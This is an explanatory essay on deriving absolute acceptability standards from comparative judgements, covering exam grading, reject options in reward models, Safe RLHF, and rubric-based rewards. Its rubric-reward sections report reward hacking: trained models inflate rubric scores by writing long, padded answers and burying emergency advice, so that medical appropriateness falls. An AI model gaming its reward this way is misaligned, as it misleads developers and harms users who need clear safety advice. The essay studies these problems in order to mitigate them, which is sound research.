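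Linking the schools shows which pupils wrote better, but not which of them deserve a particular grade. For that, examiners add scripts whose grade they already know, usually from an earlier exam. *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements* describes the aim as maintaining standards, so that a grade is no easier or harder to get than in previous years. With invented numbers, the procedure works like this:

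1. Examiners collect scripts from last year's exam, in which a grade 4 required 20 marks out of 50, and from this year's exam, which has no grade boundaries yet.
2. Judges compare the scripts without seeing their marks, and try to allow for any difference in difficulty between the two exams.
3. Software puts all the scripts on one scale. Last year's scripts with 20 marks score about −0.5.
4. Examiners find the mark at which this year's scripts also score about −0.5. If it is 22, a grade 4 now requires 22 marks.

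As with any anchor, the arbitrary zero no longer affects the result. A simpler version estimates, without the scale, how many marks a new script needs to have an even chance of being judged better than an old one.

Ofqual researchers tested both versions in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods* (2025). They used pairs of test booklets whose relative difficulty statisticians had already measured, and treated one booklet in each pair as the old exam. Forty-eight examiners took part in 17 exercises. Their boundaries were off by an average of less than 1 mark out of 25 in English, and by about 1 to 2 marks out of 50 in maths.

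The English booklets were equally difficult, though, so the judges had nothing to adjust for. For the maths boundaries that differed by more than 1.5 marks between booklets, the judges usually didn't allow for the full difference. When the "new" booklet was easier, every version of the method set the boundary too low, which would have given some pupils a grade they hadn't earned.

The exam board OCR used comparative judgement as the main evidence for grade boundaries in three qualifications in autumn 2020, when the usual statistics weren't available, according to Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *Exam board uses comparative judgement to help set GCSE grade boundaries*. Ofqual's report on its earlier pilots, *Improving awarding* (2019), calls the method "very promising" for maintaining standards, but leaves open how much weight it should carry against statistical evidence. Time is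 another obstacle. In Ofqual's 2025 study, judges took an average of 2.4 to 4.6 minutes per pair. At ten comparisons per script, with two scripts in each comparison, that is 12 to 23 minutes of judging per script. AQA considers the method impractical for large-scale exam marking.

In all these cases, the standard came from outside the comparisons. The "known" boundaries in the 2025 study came from the proportion of pupils who achieved each grade in the 2017 national exams. Comparisons transferred that standard from one test to another but could not have produced it.

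### Objections and replies

Critics can point out that a reliable ranking doesn't show that any of the work is good. All 564 geography essays could have deserved to fail, and the reported reliability could still have been 0.97. Supporters reply that training is meant to improve answers, so nobody needs to certify the candidates as acceptable along the way. Anyone who does want to certify them can add an anchor. This is a reasonable defence of training on comparisons as long as the candidates keep improving, but it doesn't help a patient who receives the best of several dangerous answers today.

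Improvement is least certain on hard prompts. If only one answer in a thousand tells the headache patient to call an ambulance, a set of 32 candidates has a 3% chance of including such an answer, and a set of 256 has a 23% chance. Judges will then mostly be ranking dangerous answers, and training will reward whatever separates them, such as a clearer layout. Developers can add expert answers, or hope that the reward model has learned from other prompts that emergencies need ambulances. Either could work, but a developer who has only comparisons may not know which prompts need help.

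Anchors could reveal those prompts, but they bring back the absolute judgement that comparisons were supposed to avoid. Supporters can concede this and argue that far fewer absolute judgements are now needed. Raters who score 10,000 answers to the same question one by one must make 10,000 absolute judgements, and each can be influenced by the previous answer. With an anchor, a panel of doctors makes one absolute judgement, taking a whole day if necessary, and everyone else only has to compare answers.

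I think this reply is convincing for school exams, where thousands of pupils answer the same question, but users of an AI model ask different questions. A judge can't learn much about whether advice on mixing two medicines is safe by comparing it with a barely acceptable reply about a headache. Developers would therefore need anchors for many kinds of prompt, or judges who can compare answers across prompts. The maths results give some reason to doubt that judges can do this, since experienced examiners couldn't fully allow for a difference in difficulty of about two marks between two similar tests. The parallel is imperfect, because examiners want to make allowances for a harder test, whereas advice to lie down in a dark room is dangerous however hard the question was. But a judge comparing answers across prompts still has to decide how much the difference between the prompts should count.

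Relying on one judgement also concentrates the risk. If the panel chooses an anchor that is too weak, the mistake affects every answer that judges compare with it, whereas most answers still get a sound verdict if one rater in a hundred is too lenient.

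## Adding a "none is acceptable" choice to comparisons

With an anchor, a panel sets the pass mark by choosing one answer. With a "none is acceptable" choice, or outside option, all the judges help set it, because they can reject the whole set whenever they compare answers. Supporters agree that judges should compare answers, but think comparisons lack a zero point separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. They think this is all that comparisons lack, and that a reject button can supply it.

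The idea comes from economics. A shopper comparing two laptops may buy neither, so a model that predicts only which laptop people prefer can't predict how many will sell. Daniel McFadden's discrete-choice models can treat "buy nothing" as another option with its own value. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), researchers first used discrete-choice models to describe how people tell stimuli apart and how they travel around cities. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply the approach to reward models.

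### How rejection fixes the zero

In Rho and Lee's model, each candidate answer i to prompt x has a value u_i to the judge. Rejecting all the candidates has the value C(x), which is the judge's threshold for that prompt. As in Thurstone's model, random error blurs every value, here including the value of rejecting, and the option that looks best wins. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell curve, then

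P(choose i) = exp(u_i) ÷ [exp(C(x)) + Σ exp(u_j)]

where the sum covers all the candidates. Only the distance from the threshold matters, so we can write R_i for u_i − C(x) and divide the top and bottom by exp(C(x)):

P(choose i) = exp(R_i) ÷ [1 + Σ exp(R_j)]

P(reject all) = 1 ÷ [1 + Σ exp(R_j)]

The 1 in the formula comes from rejection, which now has a score of exactly zero (e⁰ = 1). Without a reject option, the 1 disappears, and for two candidates the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model again.

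Dividing the first probability by the second and taking logarithms gives R_i = log[P(choose i) ÷ P(reject all)]. A positive score means that judges who saw the answer alone would accept it more often than not, and Rho and Lee treat such an answer as acceptable. Adding a constant to every answer's score no longer leaves the probabilities unchanged, because rejection stays at zero. The two sets of scores for the headache answers, which comparisons could not tell apart, now lead to very different behaviour:

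| Scores of B and A | Judge chooses B | Judge chooses A | Judge rejects both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| −4 and −5 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

B still wins 73% of the comparisons in which the judge picks a winner, but a reader could almost certainly tell the two rows apart from a dozen judgements with a reject button. Developers can also use the rejection rate to find the prompts on which the model does poorly. If judges reject nearly everything, Rho and Lee suggest training the language model on better examples first. If judges reject almost nothing, an ordinary Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

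Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) had already used the same formula for rejection in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, fitting their models to as many as 1.5 million real votes from Chatbot Arena, where voters can choose "Tie (both bad)" as well as an ordinary tie. The researchers give an imaginary bad model a fixed score of zero and predict how far above or below it each real model will score on a given prompt. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and its stronger o1 were about equally reliable at writing suspenseful horror stories, but not at arithmetic. The scores are for models, however, so they can't show whether a particular answer is safe to send.

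They also tested a system that used these scores to send each prompt to the most promising model. In January 2025 it took first place on Chatbot Arena, scoring 1389 points to the best single model's 1364. That is good evidence that the scores rank models well, but choosing the best model doesn't depend on where the zero is.

### Why more candidates can let through more bad answers

A reward model with a meaningful zero lets a system return nothing when every candidate scores below zero. But the reward model makes mistakes, and best-of-N selection tends to pick answers it has overrated. Sampling more candidates raises the chance of getting a good answer, but also the chance that a bad one scores above zero. Suppose the language model never gives the headache patient an acceptable answer, and the reward model wrongly scores 5% of the bad answers above zero. The chance of accepting a bad answer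 is then 5% with one candidate, 19% with four, and 81% with 32.

If the model sometimes gives good answers, the two effects work against each other. Rho and Lee show that, for a fixed number of good candidates, adding a bad one never lowers the chance of a false acceptance. They conclude that on hard prompts, where good answers are rare, the risk rises with N unless N is very large. Suppose that 1% of answers are good and always outscore the bad ones, and that the reward model passes 5% of bad answers. The chance of a false acceptance is then 5% with one candidate, 58% with 32, 36% with 100 and 5% with 300. A developer could therefore, in principle, avoid the problem by sampling enough answers, but only with a large budget and a reward model that reliably recognises the good ones.

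Rho and Lee propose a remedy that takes less computation, which they call best of mini-N in-loop. The language model produces a small batch of answers, and if the reward model scores the best answer so far above a threshold, the system returns it. Otherwise, the language model produces another batch, and the threshold rises because the reward model has had more chances to make a mistake. If no answer passes before the system reaches its sampling limit, it can decline to reply or pass the user to a person.

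To set the thresholds, they collect the reward model's scores for answers to hard prompts. F(r) is the share of those scores at or below r, so F(0) is the share that the reward model would reject. The threshold τ_N for N answers solves

F(τ_N)^N = F(0)

The left side is the chance that all N answers fall below the threshold, and the right side is the chance that a single answer falls below zero. If F(0) is 95%, the threshold for 32 answers must exclude 99.84% of the scores from hard prompts. The chance that at least one of 32 such answers passes is then 5%, the same as for one answer with a threshold of zero. (A system that checks after 16 answers and again after 32 gets two chances to make a mistake, which raises the figure to about 7%.)

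This protects against random errors better than against consistent ones. Rho and Lee use the reward model itself to identify hard prompts, which are those where significantly fewer than 5% of 150 answers score above zero. If the reward model consistently gives high scores to confident advice to lie down in a dark room, the headache prompt won't count as hard, and those scores won't help raise the threshold.

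### A test on film reviews

Rho and Lee tested the method with a very small language model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. They trained it on 10,000 positive film reviews, then gave it the openings of 12,000 negative reviews and had it write two continuations of each. An existing sentiment classifier scored every continuation from −1 to 1, and they counted those with positive scores as acceptable.

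The researchers simulated the judge rather than asking people to compare the continuations. They added random Gumbel noise to the two continuations' scores and to a score of zero for rejecting both, then recorded the option with the highest result. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices and tested best-of-N selection on new prompts.

False acceptances rose from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32, even though the average quality of the answers improved. Using two batches of 16 with the rising threshold cut false acceptances to 63, while the mean reward from the sentiment classifier fell only from 0.486 to 0.466.

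| Method | Bad answers accepted | Good answers rejected | Bad share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, threshold zero | 210 | 74 | 12.0% |
| Two batches of 16, threshold zero | 225 | 73 | 13.0% |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 548 | 5.6% |

The small batches saved time but didn't improve safety on their own, so the improvement came from the stricter threshold. Compared with best of 32, the rising threshold stopped 147 more bad answers but also rejected 474 more good ones, or about three good answers for every bad one. That tradeoff could make sense for a medical chatbot that can pass patients to a nurse, but might not for a tool that drafts emails.

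Rho and Lee report using 1,000 prompts, but the outcomes for each method add up to 2,000, and 210 false acceptances at their stated precision of 88% imply about 1,750 accepted answers. The comparison between methods still holds if all three were tested on the same prompts. The false acceptance rate is less certain, since 210 would be 10.5% of 2,000 prompts but 21% of 1,000.

A simulation like this can show that the statistics work when judges behave as the formula assumes, but not whether people use a reject button that way. The test was demanding in that the simulated judges were very inconsistent. If the noise had the standard size used in the formula, they would have rejected two of the worst possible continuations only 58% of the time. The reward model still learned a useful zero. The test was easy in other ways, because the judges followed the formula exactly, rejected only because of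 low scores and noise, and had the same threshold for every prompt.

### What a rejection can mean

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, distinguishes three reasons people decline to choose: the options are unattractive, the person can't decide between them, or there are too many to consider. If a judge of AI answers presses "none is acceptable" for any reason other than the first, the reward model is wrongly trained to treat those answers as unacceptable.

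| Why the judge presses the button | Example | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers are unacceptable | Both tell the patient to lie down | Rightly lowers both |
| Indifference | Both say "call 999" in nearly the same words | Wrongly lowers both |
| Conflict | Both say "call 999", but one is quicker to read and the other explains the danger better | Wrongly lowers both |
| Lack of knowledge | The judge doesn't know what the symptoms mean | Lowers both, whatever their quality |

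*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) formally distinguishes indifference from conflict. It models a judge who has several priorities and adds up the evidence for each option separately. The judge is indifferent if the total evidence is small, as when choosing whether a runaway trolley should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich. The judge is conflicted if the evidence is strong and nearly equal on both sides, as when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers. Suppose the evidence is 0.40 against 0.35 for a conflicted judge and 0.06 against 0.01 for an indifferent one. The difference is 0.05 both times, so a Bradley–Terry model based on that difference predicts the same near coin toss for both judges.

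But neither state is a rejection of both options. Flanigan and Si measure how much better one option is than the other, so two equally dangerous answers give little evidence for preferring either and count as indifference, just as two equally good answers would.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DPO Unchained*, also allow judges to decline to choose. They point out that the Bradley–Terry model forbids this, since the probabilities of preferring A to B and B to A must add up to one. In their more general theory, judges can abstain when two options are too different to compare, such as two possible conference speakers with very different careers. Under an axiom called bearability, judges must never abstain when choosing between two copies of the same option. This makes sense if abstaining means "I can't compare these", since identical answers are easy to compare, but it rules out abstaining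 to mean "I wouldn't send either". In Rho and Lee's model, a judge who saw two copies of answer A with a score of −5 would reject both 99% of the time.

Developers can avoid much of this confusion by providing separate buttons for "both good", "both bad" and "can't decide". But *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), in a human check of model answers, used a single label, "Both bad / cannot judge", for both wrong answers and items the judges couldn't assess reliably.

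Some evidence suggests that extra response options also improve the comparisons people still make. In experiments with real goods by Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (*Choice, deferral, and consistency*, 2022), some people had to choose and others could defer at a small cost. Those who could defer were generally more consistent when they did choose. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences, even when one response covered both indifference and conflict.

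A single reject button has another drawback. When judges reject both A and B 98% of the time, only about two in every 100 judgements show which answer is better, and developers need that information to train on weak answers. They could keep both kinds of information by asking two questions: which answer is better, and is the better one acceptable? The second question asks for an absolute judgement of one answer, which judges were already making implicitly when they used the reject button.

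### How the other answers move the zero

The formula also assumes that the judge's errors about different answers are independent. This is doubtful when the answers are near-copies, as they often are when one model writes them all.

Suppose judges accept an answer 60% of the time when they see it alone, which gives it a score of log(0.60 ÷ 0.40), or about 0.4. If they instead see two versions that differ only in punctuation, they will presumably still accept one about 60% of the time, or 30% each, and reject both 40% of the time. Each version then scores log(0.30 ÷ 0.40), or about −0.3, so an answer that passed on its own now fails because the set included a near-copy of it.

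Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found signs of this kind of dependence in 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes. When voters chose a winner between two versions of the same model, the results were as lopsided as if the score gap were 37% larger. This is probably because shared errors partly cancel out, as Thurstone described. Closely related models also tied more often, in 44% of votes versus 35% for unrelated models. The data concern whole models, and Bakshi and colleagues only hypothesize that the finding extends to reward models. Rho and Lee accept that their own assumption is an approximation and that similar candidates would require a more complex model.

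Training on larger sets of answers may make a reward model less accurate. In *RLHF and IIA* (2023), simulated judges mostly preferred GPT-4's answers to those of the older GPT-3.5. A reward model trained on pairs of answers picked the preferred one about 70% of the time, but one trained on sets of four did so less than half the time.

Experiments on shoppers suggest that adding an option can make people more likely to put off choosing, whereas in Rho and Lee's formula, adding a candidate always makes rejection less likely. In Dhar (1997), *Consumer Preference for a No-Choice Option*, 190 students considered buying products such as laptops and answering machines and could put off the decision. When Dhar added a second product about as attractive as the first, the share who put off choosing rose by 12 percent. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir had already reported in *Choice under Conflict* (1992)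 that enlarging or improving a set of options can lead more people to defer. *Decision Conflict and Deferral in A Class of Logit Models* (2020) describes formulas in which the appeal of opting out depends on the available options, including how close they are in value.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Forty later replications, with nearly 27,000 participants in total, cast doubt on the link between difficult choices and deferral. Shoppers can also have a reason to wait that judges don't, since a better laptop could turn up next week. Researchers could easily test the effect on AI answers by showing judges the same answer alone, beside a near-copy and beside a much worse answer, and checking whether they accept it equally often.

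### Whose tolerance sets the zero

Even when every rejection means "unacceptable", a score of zero is only as reliable as the judges' own thresholds. Rho and Lee let this threshold, C(x), vary from prompt to prompt and see this as an advantage, since people rightly tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't tolerate in a factual answer. But the model learns only how far each answer is from C(x), not C(x) itself, so a score of 1 on two prompts can reflect very different standards.

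Developers can also move the zero when they prepare the data. Suppose judges reject 80% of pairs and choose each of the two answers 10% of the time. To balance the data, a developer might drop rejected pairs until they make up only half of it. The odds of choosing a given answer over rejection rise from 1 to 8 to 1 to 2, so its score rises by log 4, or about 1.4, and an answer with a true score of −1 now passes. Rho and Lee therefore warn against rebalancing, although a developer who recorded the original proportions could subtract the error. Developers cannot recover the zero from data with every rejection removed, such as the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, which excludes pairs labelled "Neither response is valid".

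"Both are bad" accounted for 17.0% of the votes in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), but projects that collect such rejections from real people don't always use them as rejections. *RSI Arena* (2026) counts each one as half a win for both models, as it does for a tie, so two models that always failed together would get the same ratings as two that always succeeded together. Frick and colleagues keep the difference, but their zero point marks what Arena's voters would accept, and voters can misjudge an answer on a subject they don't know.

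In the case of the headache answers, suppose doctors recognise the danger and judge A and B as if they scored −5 and −4, while laypeople find the advice sensible and judge them as if they scored 1 and 2. If half the judges are doctors, the combined choices give B a score of −0.4, and the system withholds it. If only a third are doctors, B scores 0.2 and passes. Recruiting more judges in the same proportions would only make the developer more confident in that score.

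## The case for judging each answer against written criteria

If most judges don't know how dangerous the headache patient's symptoms can be, they may pass answer B. Suppose doctors write one requirement in advance, that the reply must tell the patient to get emergency care now. A layperson or an AI judge can check B against it without medical knowledge. B fails whether the judge sees it alone, beside A or beside an excellent answer.

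This is the main argument for criterion-referenced labels. Supporters apply it especially to safety rules, because they want every answer to follow a rule against dangerous advice, and an answer that is less dangerous than another can still break it. Few want to give up comparisons altogether. Several of their methods check each answer against the rules and use comparisons for everything else.

### Labels on single answers

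The simplest method needs only a pass/fail verdict on each answer. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, which they named after two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Each training example is a prompt, one answer and the label "desirable" or "undesirable". Training then tries to minimise a loss:

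desirable answer: λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

undesirable answer: λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

Here r is the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the answer's probability. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the starting model. λ_D and λ_U set how much each kind of label counts, and β sets how quickly the loss levels off.

Suppose a judge labels both headache answers undesirable. For simplicity, let β and the two weights be 1 and hold z₀ at zero. Before training, r is zero and each answer has a loss of 0.5. Halving the probability of both answers lowers each loss to 0.33, so training pushes the model away from both. The direct preference optimisation loss would stay the same, because the gap between A and B hasn't changed.

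KTO matched or beat direct preference optimisation on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one test on the same data, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of maths problems, against 40.0% for one trained with direct preference optimisation. But most of the labels came from comparisons between answers, not from judgements of whether each answer was acceptable. Ethayarajh and colleagues took public datasets of paired answers and labelled every winner desirable and every loser undesirable, an assumption they call naive. This would label B desirable. The results show that a model can learn well from labels on single answers, but they don't show what it would learn from judges applying a fixed standard.

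### A harm score with a meaningful zero

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers first label each answer safe or unsafe. An answer counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. The crowdworkers then compared answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety labels trained a cost model, which gives more harmful answers higher scores.

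For a pair in which answer w is more harmful than answer l, the cost model's loss is

−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l))

where C is the cost and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the Bradley–Terry model and depends only on the gap. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe answers below it. If A and B are both unsafe and A is worse, costs of 2 and 1 give a loss of about 0.75. Costs of −4 and −5 have the same gap but give a loss of 9.3. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the cost of an imaginary answer exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe, so each safety label works like a comparison with an anchor that nobody has to write.

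Ideally, training would make the model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee for every possible answer, so they put the limit on the average:

maximise the average of R(x, y), subject to the average of C(x, y) + d ≤ 0

R is the helpfulness reward and d is an adjustable safety margin. The algorithm raises the penalty for harm when the average cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise.

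Each answer is labeled against a strict standard, but training limits only the average cost, so safe answers can make up for unsafe ones. This brings back some of what the rule was supposed to prevent. If 19 answers have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 10, the average is −0.45, and the model meets the limit with a margin of up to 0.45 even though one answer in 20 is very harmful.

Even so, the method worked well on the small model they tested. After three rounds of training, the share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also found the answers more helpful. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights for harm, from 0.01 to 100, and none gave as good a balance as the adjustable penalty. A version that used only a safety classifier, without the harmlessness comparisons, reduced harm much less. This suggests that the labels set the zero point,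 while the comparisons show which direction is safer when most answers are on the same side of it.

Later researchers have tried to make the limit more reliable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model will meet the limit, and adds a probabilistic guarantee. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and balances reward and cost while the model produces its answer.

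### One rule at a time

A single safety label doesn't show which rule an answer broke. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) sets out 23 short rules for the chatbot Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". DeepMind asked raters to try to get the chatbot to break one rule at a time, then report whether it had. It used these verdicts to train a model to predict whether a conversation breaks a given rule. In a separate task, raters picked the best of several replies, and DeepMind trained ordinary preference models on those choices.

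Glaese and colleagues trained Sparrow on both people's preferences between answers and their judgments of whether it had broken a written rule. People preferred it to earlier versions, and when raters tried to make it break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations. Raters didn't always agree about whether Sparrow had broken a rule, and the researchers stress that their list of rules was incomplete and would need a lot of work before real use.

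Google's chatbot LaMDA used a stricter arrangement, described in *LaMDA* (2022). The model predicted a safety rating for each candidate answer, discarded any rated below a threshold regardless of quality, and ranked the rest by quality. If every answer to the headache message failed the safety check, none would be left to rank. LaMDA's developers also used its safety and quality scores to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue down to 800,000 for training.

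Since then, developers have increasingly let AI judges or computer programs apply the rules and turn the results directly into rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this practice to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method that guides training with one fixed set of principles for every task. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs wherever possible. For a question about a picture, an AI model copies the relevant value, such as a time or number, from the answer, and a program checks it. The AI model doesn't see the correct value, so it can't copy that by mistake. Answers that get stuck repeating themselves or mix languages receive a reward of zero.

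A program is harder to fool than an AI judge, but it can only apply rules that can be checked exactly. A program that searched the headache reply for "999" would pass it even if it said "there's no need to call 999".

### Rubrics as rewards

OpenAI built HealthBench, a set of 5,000 conversations, to test models, and researchers soon began to train models on rubrics too. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had AI models write rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria for about 20,000 medical prompts and a similar number of science prompts. Each criterion was labelled essential, important, optional or a "pitfall", a common error to avoid. The model being trained produced 16 answers to each prompt. An AI judge either marked each answer on every criterion separately, and the program took the weighted average, or read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall rating.

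In a further experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the AI judge used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No written criteria, only a rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A model answer to compare with | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by AI without a model answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| A rubric written by AI from a model answer | 35.9% |

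The first row also uses an absolute label, so the 12-point gap between it and the last row comes from the written standard, not from judging answers one at a time. In all three rubric rows, the judge gave one overall rating. But the comparison favours rubrics, because HealthBench itself scores answers with rubrics and because, in the main experiments, the same AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged the answers during training and in the test.

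A fixed list of general criteria for all prompts, such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, because it left out what particular questions required. This matters for safety rules, which developers usually write in general terms. The rule "don't give dangerous advice" applies to the headache message, but "send this patient to emergency care" is much easier to check.

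### Adding up criteria or requiring them all

After a judge marks each criterion, the marks have to be combined. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), a study of this step, reports that adding them up is still the default. For example, two answers to the headache message could be scored with the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*. One is long, friendly and informative but tells the patient to rest. The other says only "This could be a bleed on the brain. Call 999 now."

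| Criterion | Weight | Long answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the patient to get emergency care now | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Avoids advice that would delay care | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Explains common causes of headaches | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Lists other symptoms to watch for | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Explains how to ease the pain | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Asks about the patient's medical history | 0.3 | Yes | No |
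| Suggests keeping a record of headaches | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| **Weighted score** | **4.6** | **59%** | **41%** |

The dangerous answer gets the higher score. A conjunctive rule that requires the first two criteria would fail it regardless of its other scores, and would pass the short answer. A rule that required all seven would fail both, so the choice of which criteria to make compulsory matters a great deal. The developer could also put the short answer ahead by raising the weight of the first criterion above 1.8. But if someone then added three more useful tips to the rubric and the dangerous answer met them, that weight would be too low again.

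How the criteria are combined also affects what a model learns to improve. Suppose two criteria are worth one point each, and the model gives emergency advice in 5% of its answers and lists other symptoms in 50%. Under a weighted sum, raising either figure by 40 percentage points adds 0.4 points to the average reward, and listing symptoms is far easier to learn. If the criteria count only when an answer meets both, and the two are independent, the average reward starts at 2 × 0.05 × 0.50, or 0.05 points. The same increase in listing symptoms then adds only 0.04 points, while the same increase in emergency advice adds 0.4.

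*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether this happens in practice. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models for 300 steps on medical prompts with rubrics, repeating each run with three random seeds. They then measured two things on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the detailed rubric for each conversation, the kind of score training tries to raise. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that training never used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. An AI judge that played no part in training marked both. These are the results for the smaller model:

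| How training combined the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with a limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

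Under the weighted sum, coverage rose while appropriateness fell by more than half. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria. In another case, it wrote 2,165 characters before advising the user to call the emergency number. Two AI judges that saw the answers without a rubric also preferred the untrained model, in about 66% and 94% of pairs.

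The researchers could see the problem before training began, when they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming one more item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the criteria were grouped, naming the extra item did not raise the reward.

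Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The last row of the table adds failure clauses, which cancel a whole group if the answer does something specific, such as delaying urgent care. It's less clear that the conjunctive rule caused the improvement, because one overall score for the whole rubric worked just as well, and so did partial credit for each group. The paper concludes only that scoring every criterion separately and adding up the results lowers appropriateness.

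None of the reward methods restored the model's original appropriateness. The scores for groups of criteria are still added together, so the model can still raise its reward by writing more. Training the model to imitate the dataset's example answers did better, with an appropriateness of 66.3 and similar coverage, although it lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice medical exam by more. The effect also depends on the subject. Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 7.1 in everyday dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

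A fully conjunctive rule, which requires an answer to meet every criterion in the rubric, has its own drawback. When the researchers used one, about two-thirds of the groups of answers received identical rewards. The model could learn nothing from those groups, and coverage was lower as a result. Jourdan and Flammarion's bell-curve example predicts this weakness.

For this reason, most recent designs combine a few strict criteria with partial credit for the rest. Yu and colleagues divide criteria into essential and additional, and set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, one confirmed pitfall cancels all the credit for the answer. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents that use tools, is milder. It gives a penalty in the area of behaviour where an agent breaks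 a non-negotiable rule, then takes a weighted average across all areas. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) maps which criteria depend on others, so that an answer can't earn full credit for a later step if it missed the step before.

### Turning the standard back into a ranking

Even a strict standard can become relative again during training. Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation, which compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same prompt:

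advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

The model learns only from the advantage. If four answers have rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the best one has an advantage of 1.73. If the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, the best one has the same advantage. An answer that is only slightly less dangerous than the others in its group is therefore reinforced as strongly as the only good answer in the first group. A conjunctive rule helps because it gives all four failures a reward of zero, so none of them is reinforced, although the model then learns nothing from that prompt.

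Relative standing can also affect whether an answer passes. Before combining the criteria, Yu and colleagues stretch the scores within each group of answers to make small differences visible. When the whole group falls short, they cap the result at 0.5 so that no failing answer gets full credit. However, their formula treats 0.5 as partial success, and an answer can pass with one partial success on an essential criterion, so the best answer in a failing group can pass.

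Other researchers turn criteria into pairs so they can train with direct preference optimisation. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for legal questions that a model must answer from a set of documents. They took 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave four models six versions of the documents for each question. Three versions included the passage that answers the question, and three left it out. An AI judge then labelled each of the 2,400 answers separately.

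A fixed hierarchy of criteria turned the labels into ranked pairs of answers. If the documents don't settle the question, declining to answer beats any attempt, even a fluent or correct one. If they do, the rule compares two answers first on whether they attempt the question, then on whether the documents support them, then on correctness, and finally on completeness. The first criterion on which they differ decides the winner, so thoroughness can't make up for an unsupported claim.

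This is a written standard in a form that pairwise training can use, and it records something ordinary voters might miss, since an invented answer often looks more helpful than "the documents don't say". But converting the standard into pairs loses some information. The procedure discards ties, and only 1,220 of 3,600 possible pairs remained. If all four models invent an answer to a question the documents don't settle, no pair records that they all failed. The winner of a pair can also be unacceptable, because when two answers are equally unsupported and both are wrong, the more complete one wins.

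Training on these pairs alone raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy at picking the better answer from 59.3% to only 61.9%. Refusals tend to be much shorter than answers, so the model could confuse length with quality. After the researchers rewrote the examples to similar lengths and added pairs from outside law, accuracy reached 84.9%. A hierarchy of criteria doesn't help much if the examples also differ in some simpler way.

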